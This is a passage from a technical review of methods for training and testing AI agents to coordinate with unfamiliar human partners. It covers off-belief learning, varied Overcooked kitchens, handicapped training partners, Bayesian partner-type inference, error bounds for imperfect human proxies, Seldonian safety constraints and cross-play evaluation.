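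This would not work if the partner's future moves were treated as random too. A random Bob would quit, guess right or guess wrong with equal probability, even with the barrier gone. Removing the barrier would then be worth about −4.8, so Alice would quit instead. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained as a best response to a random partner did quit.

For a given baseline and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, there is only one off-belief policy, so agents from separate training runs should all learn it. In Hanabi, agents with a random baseline nearly did, averaging 20.92 with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues then used the trained policy as the baseline for another round, which lets the agent infer a little from its partner's choices. For instance, a partner that avoids a move that looked good probably knows something. After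 four levels, the average score with a clone of human play had risen from 13.56 to 16.76, compared with 8.55 for an other-play agent. Cui and colleagues got competitive results with a simpler chain, in which each level is a best response to the one below and all levels train at the same time.

An off-belief agent is unlikely to read too much into what a person has done, but it still expects the person to play well from now on. The same assumption made the partner's mistake so damaging in Carroll and colleagues' cooperative tree. The method also needs players to take turns. If both act at once and the game then ends, as in the corridor, the method is identical to self-play. A designer can get around this by treating one player as moving first and hiding that move from the other, but the policy may depend on which player is treated as first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt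 to each other and form new conventions within a game, which the method can't do.

### Varying the task

An agent that always trains in the same kitchen can memorize a routine. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, keep self-play but change the layout m from one episode to the next:

max over π of E[J_m(π, π)].

The first test used an open grid where two agents earn a reward for standing on different green squares. When the squares never move, one agent can learn always to go up and the other always to go down, but an agent that always goes up fails with a new partner that does the same. When the squares and starting positions change every time, a fixed route doesn't work, so the agent has to respond to where its partner is going. The agent earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with an unfamiliar partner on a new layout,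 where a perfectly responsive agent would have earned 0.955.

Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for Overcooked that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they kept the five standard kitchens out of training. Agents trained across many kitchens coped with new ones, but those trained in a single kitchen, including fictitious co-play agents, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. People move their furniture, so this is a serious weakness for applications such as household robots.

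Jha and colleagues also report that their agent had the fewest collisions with people on average, though another method scored higher. They suggest it learned to keep out of the way as a general norm, because bumping into someone wastes time in almost any kitchen, whereas a rule like "always go clockwise" helps only in some. If that explanation is right, the agent keeps clear of people because doing so usually saves time, and it may stop when pushing through is quicker.

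Changing the layout doesn't remove every convention, though. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Jha and colleagues' method on a foraging task where two agents must meet at the same one of two goals. The agents handled new goal positions well but did worse with partners from other training runs. The result probably differs between tasks because practice with different goal positions doesn't teach an agent which goal a stranger will choose.

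Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, varies both partners and layouts. They train several agents by self-play across many kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each, as in fictitious co-play. Then they freeze this population and train a new agent with partners drawn from it, again across many kitchens. The objective is

max over π of E[J_m(π, μ)] − λ L_pred,

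where the average is over both layouts m and partners μ. L_pred measures how badly the agent predicts the next state of the game. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so good predictions require the agent to learn something about its partner. Removing this term clearly lowered the scores with unfamiliar partners. In the foraging task, with both the partner and the goal positions new, the full method scored about twice as much as varying the layout alone.

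The study also measured the diversity of several partner populations as the entropy of the population's average choice minus the average entropy of each member's choice. Two agents that always turn in opposite directions get the maximum score for a pair, while two that both flip a coin get zero because their choice probabilities are the same. The new population scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play's and 0.43 for one built specifically to be diverse, but the agent trained with the new population did best, including with real people. A higher diversity score therefore doesn't guarantee a better-prepared agent, though the varied kitchens and the prediction term may account for much of the result.

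### Partners with handicaps

Partners can also differ because something gets in their way. Kang and colleagues' State-Blocked Coordination, published in May 2026, marks certain situations as off limits for the training partners and charges them for going there:

R̃ = R − α · 1[s′ ∈ S̃],

where S̃ is the set of blocked states, α is the size of the penalty, and the bracket equals 1 when the next state is blocked and 0 otherwise. A cook who must avoid the short route to the pot will take the long one, or pass onions over the counter. In practice, Kang and colleagues use a smoother penalty that grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state.

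The method trains two policies side by side. The first, a handicapped policy, receives information about which states are blocked and learns to work around them. The second, the agent intended for deployment, receives the original reward and no information about blocked states. It trains half the time with a copy of itself and half with the handicapped policy. In Counter Circuit, its average return with partners from other training runs was 168. Removing the handicapped partners from training lowered that to 38, and removing the copies lowered it to 69.

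Some blocks, such as one on picking up dishes, would make a partner useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much each block would reduce the return, ΔV, and choose which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV), where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a block that lowers the return by 3 points is about 12 times less likely than one that lowers it by 0.5. As a result, the agent mostly meets partners who are inefficient but purposeful. This describes people who take a roundabout route, but not people who freeze or forget what they were doing.

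Kang and colleagues use the penalty to push partners toward different ways of working. They say explicitly that its purpose is not safety, though a safety engineer might use a similar penalty to keep a robot away from dangerous places. The penalty applies only to the training partner, so the deployed agent does not learn to avoid anything from it.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give simulated partners handicaps taken from research on human reactions and perception. In a spacecraft-landing game called Lunar Lander, the agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. Each partner has its own average delays, which range from 80 to 110 milliseconds for processing what it sees, 60 to 80 for pressing a key, and 120 to 150 for recovering before it acts again. The actual delay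 varies from one press to the next and is occasionally much longer.

The partners also miss small changes. Depending on the partner, a change in speed must reach 7 to 11% before the partner notices it, and a change in tilt must reach 4.5 to 8%. These thresholds are adjusted somewhat at low speeds and near upright. A partner with a 10% threshold that last registered a falling speed of 1.0 keeps acting as if the speed were 1.0 until it reaches 1.1. Slow changes add up, so the partner eventually notices them, though it may be late.

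Simmons and colleagues compared these partners with 20 people who were new to the game. Everyone played alone:

| Measure | People | With handicaps | Without handicaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time with no control pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Average delay in correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

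Over all 22 measures, the handicapped partners were clearly closer to people than ordinary agents were, but their distance from people was still about 3.5 times the distance between two random halves of the human group. The delay in correcting a tilt may matter most for safety. People took more than twice as long as the handicapped partners to correct one, so an agent that trained with these partners and relied on them to level the craft would learn to expect help too soon.

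The simulated partners also learned the game alone and never saw what the main engine was doing, so they don't adjust to a teammate as a person might. Simmons and colleagues present this as a deliberately cautious choice, because an agent trained with a very responsive partner may learn to rely on help that people won't give. A planned study with 100 participants will test whether the approach works with real people.

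### Working out what kind of partner this is

The methods so far mostly prepare the agent before it meets a partner, whereas research on ad hoc teamwork has more often focused on what the agent does afterward. A common approach starts with a list of partner types, each a complete policy that gives the probability of every action. Mirsky and colleagues describe several sources for such lists, including experts, recorded data and reinforcement learning. One research team took its types from programs that a large class of students had written for an assignment.

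*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) sets out a widely used version. The agent begins with a prior belief P(θ) about each type θ and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the partner act:

Pr(θ | H) = η P(θ) Π π_θ(aₜ | Hₜ).

H is the history so far, Hₜ is the history before action aₜ, and η scales the beliefs so that they sum to 1. Each time the partner acts, the agent multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would have acted that way. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, weighting each type by its belief in that type.

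Suppose a robot meets a person in the corridor and considers three types. One keeps right, one keeps left, and one is distracted and wanders. The robot sees the person take a step to the right, and then another:

| Type | Prior belief | Chance of a step right | Product after one step | Belief after one step | Belief after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps right | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
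| Keeps left | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Distracted | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The three products add up to 0.49, and dividing each by 0.49 gives the beliefs after one step. As before, the payoffs are 1 for passing, −5 for a crash and 0.5 for slowing down. If the robot swerves to its own right, it always crashes into a person who keeps left and crashes into a distracted one half the time. After one step, the chance of a crash is about 12%, so swerving is worth 0.88 − 0.61 = 0.27. That is less than 0.5, so the robot slows down. After two steps, the chance is about 3.5%, swerving is worth 0.79, and the robot swerves.

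The robot's caution again comes from the payoffs. If crashing carried no penalty, swerving would have an expected payoff of 0.6 before the person had taken a step, and the robot would swerve despite a 40% chance of crashing. Some research on ad hoc teamwork adds safety constraints instead of relying on the payoffs.

The calculation depends on how well the listed types match the real partner. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019), the true type is always on the list. *E-HBA* (2019) leaves open whether the partner matches one of the types, which is more realistic for people. The probabilities assigned to the types add up to 1 either way. A person who steps right twice to avoid a puddle and then cuts left to a doorway fits none of the three types well, but the robot would still assign a 94% probability to this person keeping right.

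The formula also works poorly for people who change. Multiplying over the whole history treats the type as permanent, so after a long run of steps to the right, it takes a similar amount of contrary evidence to reverse the estimate. A type that gives an observed action a probability of zero is ruled out for good. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) handles change by tracking which skill the partner is currently using and allowing for a switch before each update. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that when there are several partners, researchers usually simplify by treating the partners' types as independent, but those of a parent and child walking together clearly aren't.

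*RecBayes* (2025) addresses the case where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and must infer both which team it has joined and what the team is doing. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model reads a summary of the partner's behavior and assigns the partner to a type using written descriptions. The agent then plays the best response to that type. Committing to one type is simpler than averaging over several, but it discards the uncertainty that made the robot in the corridor slow down.

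An agent with a memory can learn to roughly infer its partner's type by training with a varied population. Zhang and colleagues could read their agent's estimate of its partner's skill from its internal state, and the estimate became more accurate as the game went on. With a weak partner, the agent put its onion in the pot closest to full, so that at least one soup would get made. With people, the estimate loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they said they had. But the population contained only three skill levels, from early, middle and late in training, so the agent has to place every person somewhere on that scale.

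### Rare behavior and missing penalties

Most of these methods maximize an average return over some range of partners, layouts or labels. Behavior that never appears in that range has no effect on what the agent learns, and rare behavior has little. Suppose one training partner in 100 stops suddenly in front of the agent, and the agent hits that partner unless the agent was already moving slowly. The penalty for a collision is 5 points, and moving slowly lowers the score by 0.1 points in every episode. Avoiding the collisions saves only 0.05 points per episode on average, so training favors moving faster and hitting that partner. GOAT's adversary could make such a partner more common, but only if the partner also produced high regret.

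In the standard Overcooked task, which has no collision penalty, slowing down would save almost no points. Lunar Lander subtracts 100 points for a crash, but Simmons and colleagues compare their agents by average return, which also depends on fuel use and landing position. A designer can add a safety term and maximize E[J(π, μ) − λ C(π, μ)], where λ sets the penalty for each safety event. In the example, a collision would have to subtract more than 10 points in total before slowing down was worthwhile. Even a very large λ would have no effect if no partner in the population ever stopped.

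## What theory says about a wrong model of the partner

No proxy behaves exactly like a person. If we know how much the two can differ at each step, we can use probability theory to calculate an upper limit on how much more dangerous an agent can be with the person than with the proxy. For long episodes this limit is very loose, and the actual difference in danger depends on what kind of mistake the proxy makes and whether the task leaves room for error.

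### A limit on the added risk

Total variation is a standard measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each action. If a proxy steps aside with probability 0.98 and a person with probability 0.80, and both otherwise walk on, the total variation is ½(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18. Suppose the total variation between proxy and person is at most e in every situation that can come up in an episode of T steps.

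The limit comes from an argument known as coupling, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses to compare two versions of an agent's policy. It works equally well for two partners. Imagine running the same episode twice, once with the person and once with the proxy, with the same random numbers for everything else. If the total variation is at most e, we can draw the two partners' actions together so that each partner keeps its own probabilities and the actions match with probability at least 1 − e. As long as they match, both episodes stay in the same situation, and the argument applies again at the next step. The two episodes are therefore identical from start to finish with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Identical episodes contain the same safety events, so

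Pr(safety event with the person) ≤ Pr(safety event with the proxy) + 1 − (1 − e)^T.

For an Overcooked game of 400 steps, the limit on the added risk is:

| Largest difference at any step, e | Limit on the added risk |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 3.9% |
| 0.000025 | 1% |

The limit guarantees almost nothing if a proxy differs from a person by even 1% at each step. To guarantee an added risk below 1%, the proxy can differ by only about one action in 40,000. Carroll and colleagues had recorded only about that many moves in total for most kitchens, far too few to confirm such a small difference.

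### Why a loose limit doesn't prove a large gap

The limit is calculated as if every difference between person and proxy caused an accident. This can be close to the truth. If a person backs into the robot's path with probability 0.01 at each step, and the proxy never does, the risk over 400 steps rises from 0 to 98%. But if the two differ only in which of two equally good counters they put the onions on, the risk may not change at all. Most cases probably fall in between. With e = 0.01, the two partners' actions differ about four times in 400 steps. If one difference in 1,000 leads to a collision, the added risk is about 0.4%. The limit also applies to decreases in risk, since a person may be more careful than the proxy.

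*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) examines the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's expected return when the model of its environment is wrong. The lemma also covers a wrong model of the partner, because an agent can treat its partner as part of the environment, as *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) does.

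Suppose that each situation is worth between 0 and 1 points and that an episode lasts 400 steps on average, so the highest possible return is 400 points. With e = 0.01, the original lemma allows an error of about 1,600 points, four times the highest possible return. The figure is so high because the lemma adds a new error at every step, even after the model is already completely wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and modeled probabilities still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − e)^t, and this lowers the limit to about 320 points.

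No general limit can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In one version of a task, the agent stays forever in a state that gives 1 point per step. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no points. A kitchen has few traps like this, since a cook can pick up a misplaced onion, but a serious collision is much more like one.

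### How a clone's errors compound

A similar argument explains why the mistakes of cloned policies can build up. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a clone that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never recovers from it. If the first mistake comes at step t, which happens with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), the clone loses the reward for the remaining T − t + 1 steps of the episode. For small ε, the average loss is about εT²/2 steps of reward. With ε = 0.0001, the clone loses about 8 steps of reward in a 400-step episode and about 31 in an 800-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

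The upper limit on the chance of an accident grows more slowly than the clone's loss, roughly as eT while it is small, because accidents after the first don't add to it. If a safety event could happen at every step, the limit on the average number of events would grow with T², as the clone's loss does.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes when errors grow quadratically and notes that earlier researchers found a task with only three states where they do. The growth also depends on how well a player can recover, which the paper measures with μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the original player takes over again immediately afterward. When μ is small, a developer can avoid quadratic growth by repeatedly asking the original player what to do in the situations the clone gets into. A wrong step in Overcooked usually wastes a moment,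 but when someone steps in front of a car, taking over a second later may not help. Good results in games where mistakes are easy to fix are therefore weak evidence about accidents.

Foster and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning with the cross-entropy loss can avoid quadratic growth without extra questions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the possible reward that the clone lost did not increase with episode length. The proof requires that the original player always does the same thing in the same situation, that the clone uses the same parameters at every step, and that its network can represent the player's policy exactly.

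People don't fit these conditions well because they vary what they do. Foster and colleagues show that for such players, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless the task allows recovery. A clone may also be unable to represent a person at all. Carroll and colleagues' clones, for instance, had no memory of what they had just tried. Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model fits the original exactly, cloning by predicting the next action can amplify the error in proportion to the episode's length.

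These results also assume that researchers measure the clone's accuracy in the situations that the recorded people reached, but a newly trained agent may create other situations. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma in which error comes from the model's inaccuracy and from the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. A best response to a clone can greatly increase that difference.

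### When a small error changes the agent's decision

So far the agent's policy has been fixed, but training chooses the policy, and a modest error in the proxy can lead it to choose a dangerous one. Suppose a robot and a person arrive at a doorway together. If the robot goes first and the person yields, the robot gains 1 point. If the person doesn't yield, they collide and the robot loses 20. Waiting gains 0. When the person yields with probability y, going first is worth

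y − 20(1 − y) = 21y − 20,

which is positive only if y is above 20/21, or about 95.2%.

If the proxy yields 98% of the time, going first is worth 0.58 points, so the robot learns to go first. If real people yield 80% of the time, going first is worth −3.2 points, and the robot collides with them in 20% of encounters instead of 2%, a transfer gap of 18 percentage points. The coupling limit is exact here because there is only one decision, the total variation between the proxy and real people is 0.18, and every extra failure to yield causes a collision.

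A small change in the proxy would have prevented all of these collisions. A proxy that yields 95% of the time still yields 15 percentage points more often than real people, but it makes going first worth −0.05 points, so the robot learns to wait and never hits anyone. In this example, a proxy that yields too rarely reduces performance but does not cause collisions. If it yields 60% of the time and people yield 99% of the time, the robot waits when it could have gained 0.79 points per encounter by going first.

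As in the corridor, the robot's caution also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for a collision is c points, the threshold is c/(1 + c). For a penalty of 100 points, the threshold is 99.0%, so the robot would learn to wait even if it trained with the proxy that yields 98% of the time.

The usual checks on a proxy could easily miss this error. If the doorway decision takes up one step in 400 and the proxy is perfect everywhere else, the average total variation over the episode is 0.18/400 = 0.00045, so the proxy would look almost flawless when judged by how well it predicts people's moves on average.

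### Safety constraints with a confidence level

A designer can require evidence that a policy meets a safety constraint before anyone uses it, instead of relying on the return to balance speed against collisions. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents with unfamiliar teammates. Seldonian machine learning is a general approach in which the user specifies unwanted behavior and the acceptable chance of failing to prevent it.

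The method needs recorded episodes, the policies the agent followed in them, a list of candidate policies, and a list of types that the teammates might belong to. The user also supplies a measure g of good behavior, such as the negative of the number of collisions, a minimum d for its average, and a failure probability δ. The aim is to pick the candidate with the highest return among those that satisfy

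Pr(g(π) ≥ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the method should have at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that breaks the constraint. The constraint applies to an average, so a policy that meets it may still cause some collisions.

The main difficulty is to estimate how a new policy would behave from episodes in which the agent followed an old one. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have made more likely:

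w = Π [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)].

Suppose the recorded robot went first at the doorway half the time, and the new policy always goes first. Each episode in which the robot went first gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the others get 0. In long episodes with many decisions, the weights for each decision multiply, and the estimate becomes very noisy.

Zorzi and colleagues reduce the noise with a doubly robust estimator. They use part of the data to estimate the rules of the game and to find the type that best explains each teammate's actions. From these they predict Q̂, the future value of g after each action, and V̂, its value in each situation under the new policy. For each episode in the rest of the data, the estimate is

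Σ γᵗ [w_t (gₜ − Q̂ₜ) + w_{t−1} V̂ₜ],

where w_t is the product of the weights up to step t and γ is a discount that reduces the value of later steps. V̂ supplies the prediction, and the first term corrects it using what actually happened. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the noisy weights do little damage. If the method picks the wrong teammate type, the estimate is noisier but still correct on average. A wrong model of the partner therefore doesn't by itself undermine the safety test, as it does in ordinary training with a proxy.

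The method then calculates a lower confidence limit on g for each candidate. With four candidates and δ = 0.05, each has to pass at 0.0125, because the chance that a bad candidate passes by luck grows with the number tested. If none passes, the method returns "no solution." In the doorway example, a designer could then leave the robot waiting until there was more data.

Zorzi and colleagues tried two ways of calculating the limit. Student's t-distribution needs less data but is only approximate for small samples. The alternative, a Bernstein inequality, is meant to hold for any sample size. It requires estimates that are never negative, so they add a constant to them. Their proof that the constant is large enough assumes that the weights lie between 0 and 1. Weights can be larger, like the 2 in the doorway example, so the formal guarantee doesn't quite follow as written.

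The method still worked well in three simulated games. In Chain World, three players advance along ten states only when they all choose the same action, and the constraint required a minimum level of agreement. The method never accepted a policy that broke the constraint, while a baseline that chose the policy with the highest estimated return broke it in 10 to 25% of runs. With only 20 recorded episodes, the version using Student's t found an acceptable policy about a quarter of the time. In a two-player version of Blackjack, the Student's t version accepted a few bad policies when there was very little data. Otherwise, the method accepted no policies until it had at least 5,000 episodes. In a foraging game, where two players must often work together to collect food, the Student's t version found an acceptable policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes and never accepted a bad one.

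Two of these constraints measured agreement and the foraging constraint measured the return, so none measured physical safety. The teammates followed fixed, handwritten policies that were always on the list of types, and no people took part. The method worked best when the recorded agent had behaved quite randomly. In Blackjack and foraging, it rarely found a solution if that agent had taken random actions less than 30% of the time. A robot that moved at random almost a third of the time around people to collect such data could hurt someone before the safety test began.

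### When the partner responds to the policy

The weights in importance sampling leave out the teammate. To include it, let h(b | s) be the probability that the teammate chooses action b in situation s. Each step then contributes

[π_new(a | s) · h_new(b | s)] / [π_old(a | s) · h_old(b | s)].

Zorzi and colleagues assume that the teammate's choices are stationary, meaning that h stays the same after the recordings, and independent of the agent's policy. Then h_new equals h_old and the two cancel. The teammate can still react to what the agent is visibly doing, because that is part of the situation, but its reaction in a given situation can't depend on what it has learned about the agent's habits.

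People do learn an agent's habits. Suppose the recorded robot went first in half of its encounters, and people yielded in 98% of those. The method would estimate a 2% collision rate for a robot that always goes first. But once people get used to that robot, they might yield only 80% of the time, which would make the true collision rate 20%. The factor that canceled should have been 0.20/0.02 = 10 for each encounter where the person didn't yield. More recordings of the old robot would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 2%.

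Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, observed people changing in this direction. In a simulation, an autonomous car tried to slow down human drivers, using a fixed model of how people respond and ignoring earlier encounters. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had 36 encounters on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded anyway. The people at the wheel also made more progress, even though they had practised until they consistently drove at an expert level before the encounters began. The study shows that a fixed model of people can go out of date, but it doesn't show that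 this caused accidents, because Sagheb and colleagues analyzed only yielding and progress.

Even a gradual change in people's behavior can make a robot's policy unsafe. If people yield 98% of the time in the first encounter and one percentage point less each time after that, going first stops being worthwhile at the fourth encounter. A robot that kept going first would have about 7 collisions in 36 encounters, compared with the 0.7 predicted from the initial yielding rate. People can also adapt in ways that make them safer, as Carroll and colleagues' participants did when they learned to keep out of the self-play agent's way. Such adaptation also invalidates the guarantee, but does no harm.

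Some methods replace the assumption that people stay the same with a weaker one. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) assume that behavior changes according to a fixed rule. In their example, a robot earns 8 points a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. A method that treats the wear as having outside causes will recommend running every day. People's patience with a pushy robot might also wear out, and if it did so at a steady rate, earlier encounters could help predict later ones. A person who changes abruptly after one near miss would be much harder to predict.

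*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on how much the agent's policy can affect people. In its example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a zone wide enough to contain the real path with, say, 95% probability. If the car starts driving differently, the pedestrian may walk differently too, so the method assumes that a change in the car's controls moves the pedestrian's path by at most a fixed multiple β of that change. With β = 2 meters per unit, a change of 0.2 units requires 0.4 meters of extra room. The car then drives with the new policy, collects new data and adjusts the zone again. The guarantee held in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. With real people, a designer would have to know β and start with a zone that was already safe, and a pedestrian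 who suddenly decides to run across the road may change path by more than any useful value of β allows.

An agent could instead learn about each partner as it goes, but no learning method works with every partner that adapts. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) illustrates the problem with two possible partners for an agent named Alice. Cooperation is worth 2 points per round. One partner cooperates as long as Alice always plays her first action, and the other as long as she always plays her second. After a single wrong action, her partner switches permanently to a safe option worth 1 point. Alice can't find out which partner she has without risking this, so she can guarantee an average of at most 1.5 points per round.

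Loftin and Oliehoek then prove that learning can fail even with partners who never hold a permanent grudge, because such a partner can take longer and longer to respond to a change in Alice's behavior. These results concern payoffs and the worst possible partner, so they don't show that people are impossible to learn about. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts rationally toward a shared goal. That may be reasonable for two cooks in a kitchen, but the goals in Sagheb and colleagues' study conflicted, since the drivers wanted to get ahead and the car's objective was to slow them down.

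## Tests that use only simulated partners

Theoretical limits are too loose to predict whether a particular agent will collide with people, so developers usually test it with simulated partners first. These tests can repeat a rare situation many times and show that an agent fails with partners it didn't train with, but they can't show how closely those partners resemble people.

### Pairing agents from separate training runs

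The most common test is cross-play. The training runs usually differ only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the chance events in training, and each agent plays with every other. Players often have different roles or starting positions, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both ways of assigning them:

XP(π, π′) = ½ [J(π¹, π′²) + J(π′¹, π²)],

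where π¹ and π² are the policies that agent π follows in the first and second role. The scores form a square table with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. The average on the diagonal minus the average of the other cells is the cross-play gap.

A few bad training runs can distort this average. Wolski and colleagues trained one group of eight agents in which three were noticeably weaker than the rest. At least one of those three was in 18 of the 28 possible pairs.

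*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible causes of a large gap: some training runs produced poor agents, the agents play well but fail in unfamiliar situations, or the agents learned incompatible conventions. The gap alone isn't enough to determine which cause is responsible.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be just as misleading. Kang and colleagues tested their own method and one that trains an agent with a deliberately varied population. In Forced Coordination, the second method's agents averaged 38 with copies of themselves and 43 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 200 with their copies. The gap was small because the second method's agents cooked badly with everyone. Kang and colleagues' own method had a gap of 78 in Counter Circuit, but its cross-play score of 168 was the highest of any method there. The cross-play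 score is therefore usually more informative than the gap.

Even a high cross-play score may not carry over to other partners. Jha and colleagues point out that every training run might happen to learn the same habit, such as always circling clockwise. The agents would then cooperate perfectly with each other and still run into anyone who walked the other way. Chirra and colleagues found something similar in Hanabi, where they also paired agents with proxies trained on human games:

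| Training method | With copies | Cross-play | With the human proxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| Self-play rewarded for varied choices | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 |

Rewarding agents for varied choices nearly eliminated the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, but they did no better with the human proxies than ordinary self-play agents did. Agents from separate training runs had apparently learned compatible ways of playing that the proxies didn't share. Agents trained with off-belief learning scored slightly lower in cross-play but far higher with the proxies.

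Researchers can make cross-play harder by varying more than the seed. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of the other-play method for Yokai, a cooperative card game, and discarded 11 that played poorly even with copies of themselves. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, about the same as the 4.89 averaged by agents from the same version. For this method and game, changing the seed was a good substitute for having different developers write the code. Researchers can also pair agents trained by different methods, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls inter-algorithm cross-play. This would expose the clockwise habit if another method produced agents that circled counterclockwise.

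Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings predict results with real people. The rankings are also based on returns. A researcher could use the same games to fill the same table with each pair's average number of collisions, which would show whether high-scoring pairs were also safe.

### Designing the test partners

Cross-play uses whatever partners training happens to produce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, instead create partners with chosen preferences. They start from a list of events in the game, such as picking up a dish, and give each partner the reward

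r_w = r + Σ_j w_j φ_j,

where r is the ordinary team reward, φ_j is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and w_j is a bonus or penalty for that event. A partner with a bonus for picking up dishes will tend to fetch them itself, and one with a penalty will leave them to its teammate. Keeping r in the formula discourages sabotage. Each partner trains alongside a second agent that receives only r, so the process also produces an approximate best response to that partner.

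Many of these partners are redundant as tests. A cook who stands still in a corner and one who paces up and down there behave differently, but both leave all the cooking to the agent. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners whose best responses differ. They record in a vector θᵢ how often each event occurs when the best response to partner i plays with that partner. The similarity of two best responses is Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and the diversity of a set of partners is the determinant of the matrix K. For two partners whose vectors have length 1, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is their similarity. It is 0 if they require the same response, 0.36 if s = 0.8, and 1 if the responses share no events. ZSC-Eval draws many random sets, favoring those with large determinants, and keeps the most diverse one. It then adds less-trained versions of the chosen partners to test the agent with less skilled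 ones.

The agent's score compares its return with each partner μᵢ to what the best response achieves with that partner:

BR-Prox(π) = Aggrᵢ [J(π, μᵢ) / J(BR(μᵢ), μᵢ)].

If an agent earns 60 points with a clumsy partner when the best response earns 80, the ratio of its return to the best response's is 0.75. If it earns 100 with a skilled partner when the best response earns 200, the ratio is 0.5. The agent falls further short of what was possible with the skilled partner, although judging by raw returns it would seem to cooperate better with that partner. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the agents they tested, which did worse by this measure with expert partners than with moderate ones.

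Aggr is the method for combining the ratios. Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. If the ratios for eight partners are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the result is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the agent scored zero with the first two partners. Dropping the extremes makes comparisons between methods more stable, but a safety test should look closely at the two partners with the lowest ratios. ZSC-Eval also limits the size and number of the bonuses and penalties to exclude unusual behavior, so the test may leave out some of the most hazardous partners.

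Wang and colleagues then had people play with agents from five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from three kinds of simulated partner. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical:

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clones of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
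| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This is some of the best evidence that a test without people can predict results with people, and that the choice of simulated partners matters a great deal. But the comparison is small. All the rankings put self-play last, so they can differ only in how they order the other four methods, and in Coordination Ring the clones predicted the human ranking just as well. The agreement also covers only how the methods rank by score, so all five could score much lower with people, or collide with them far more often, without changing the order.

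Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers must list the events by hand and can't anticipate everything. For example, a designer could add bumping into the agent, but a person's hesitation or sudden change of mind would be harder to express as a bonus or penalty.

### Testing chosen situations

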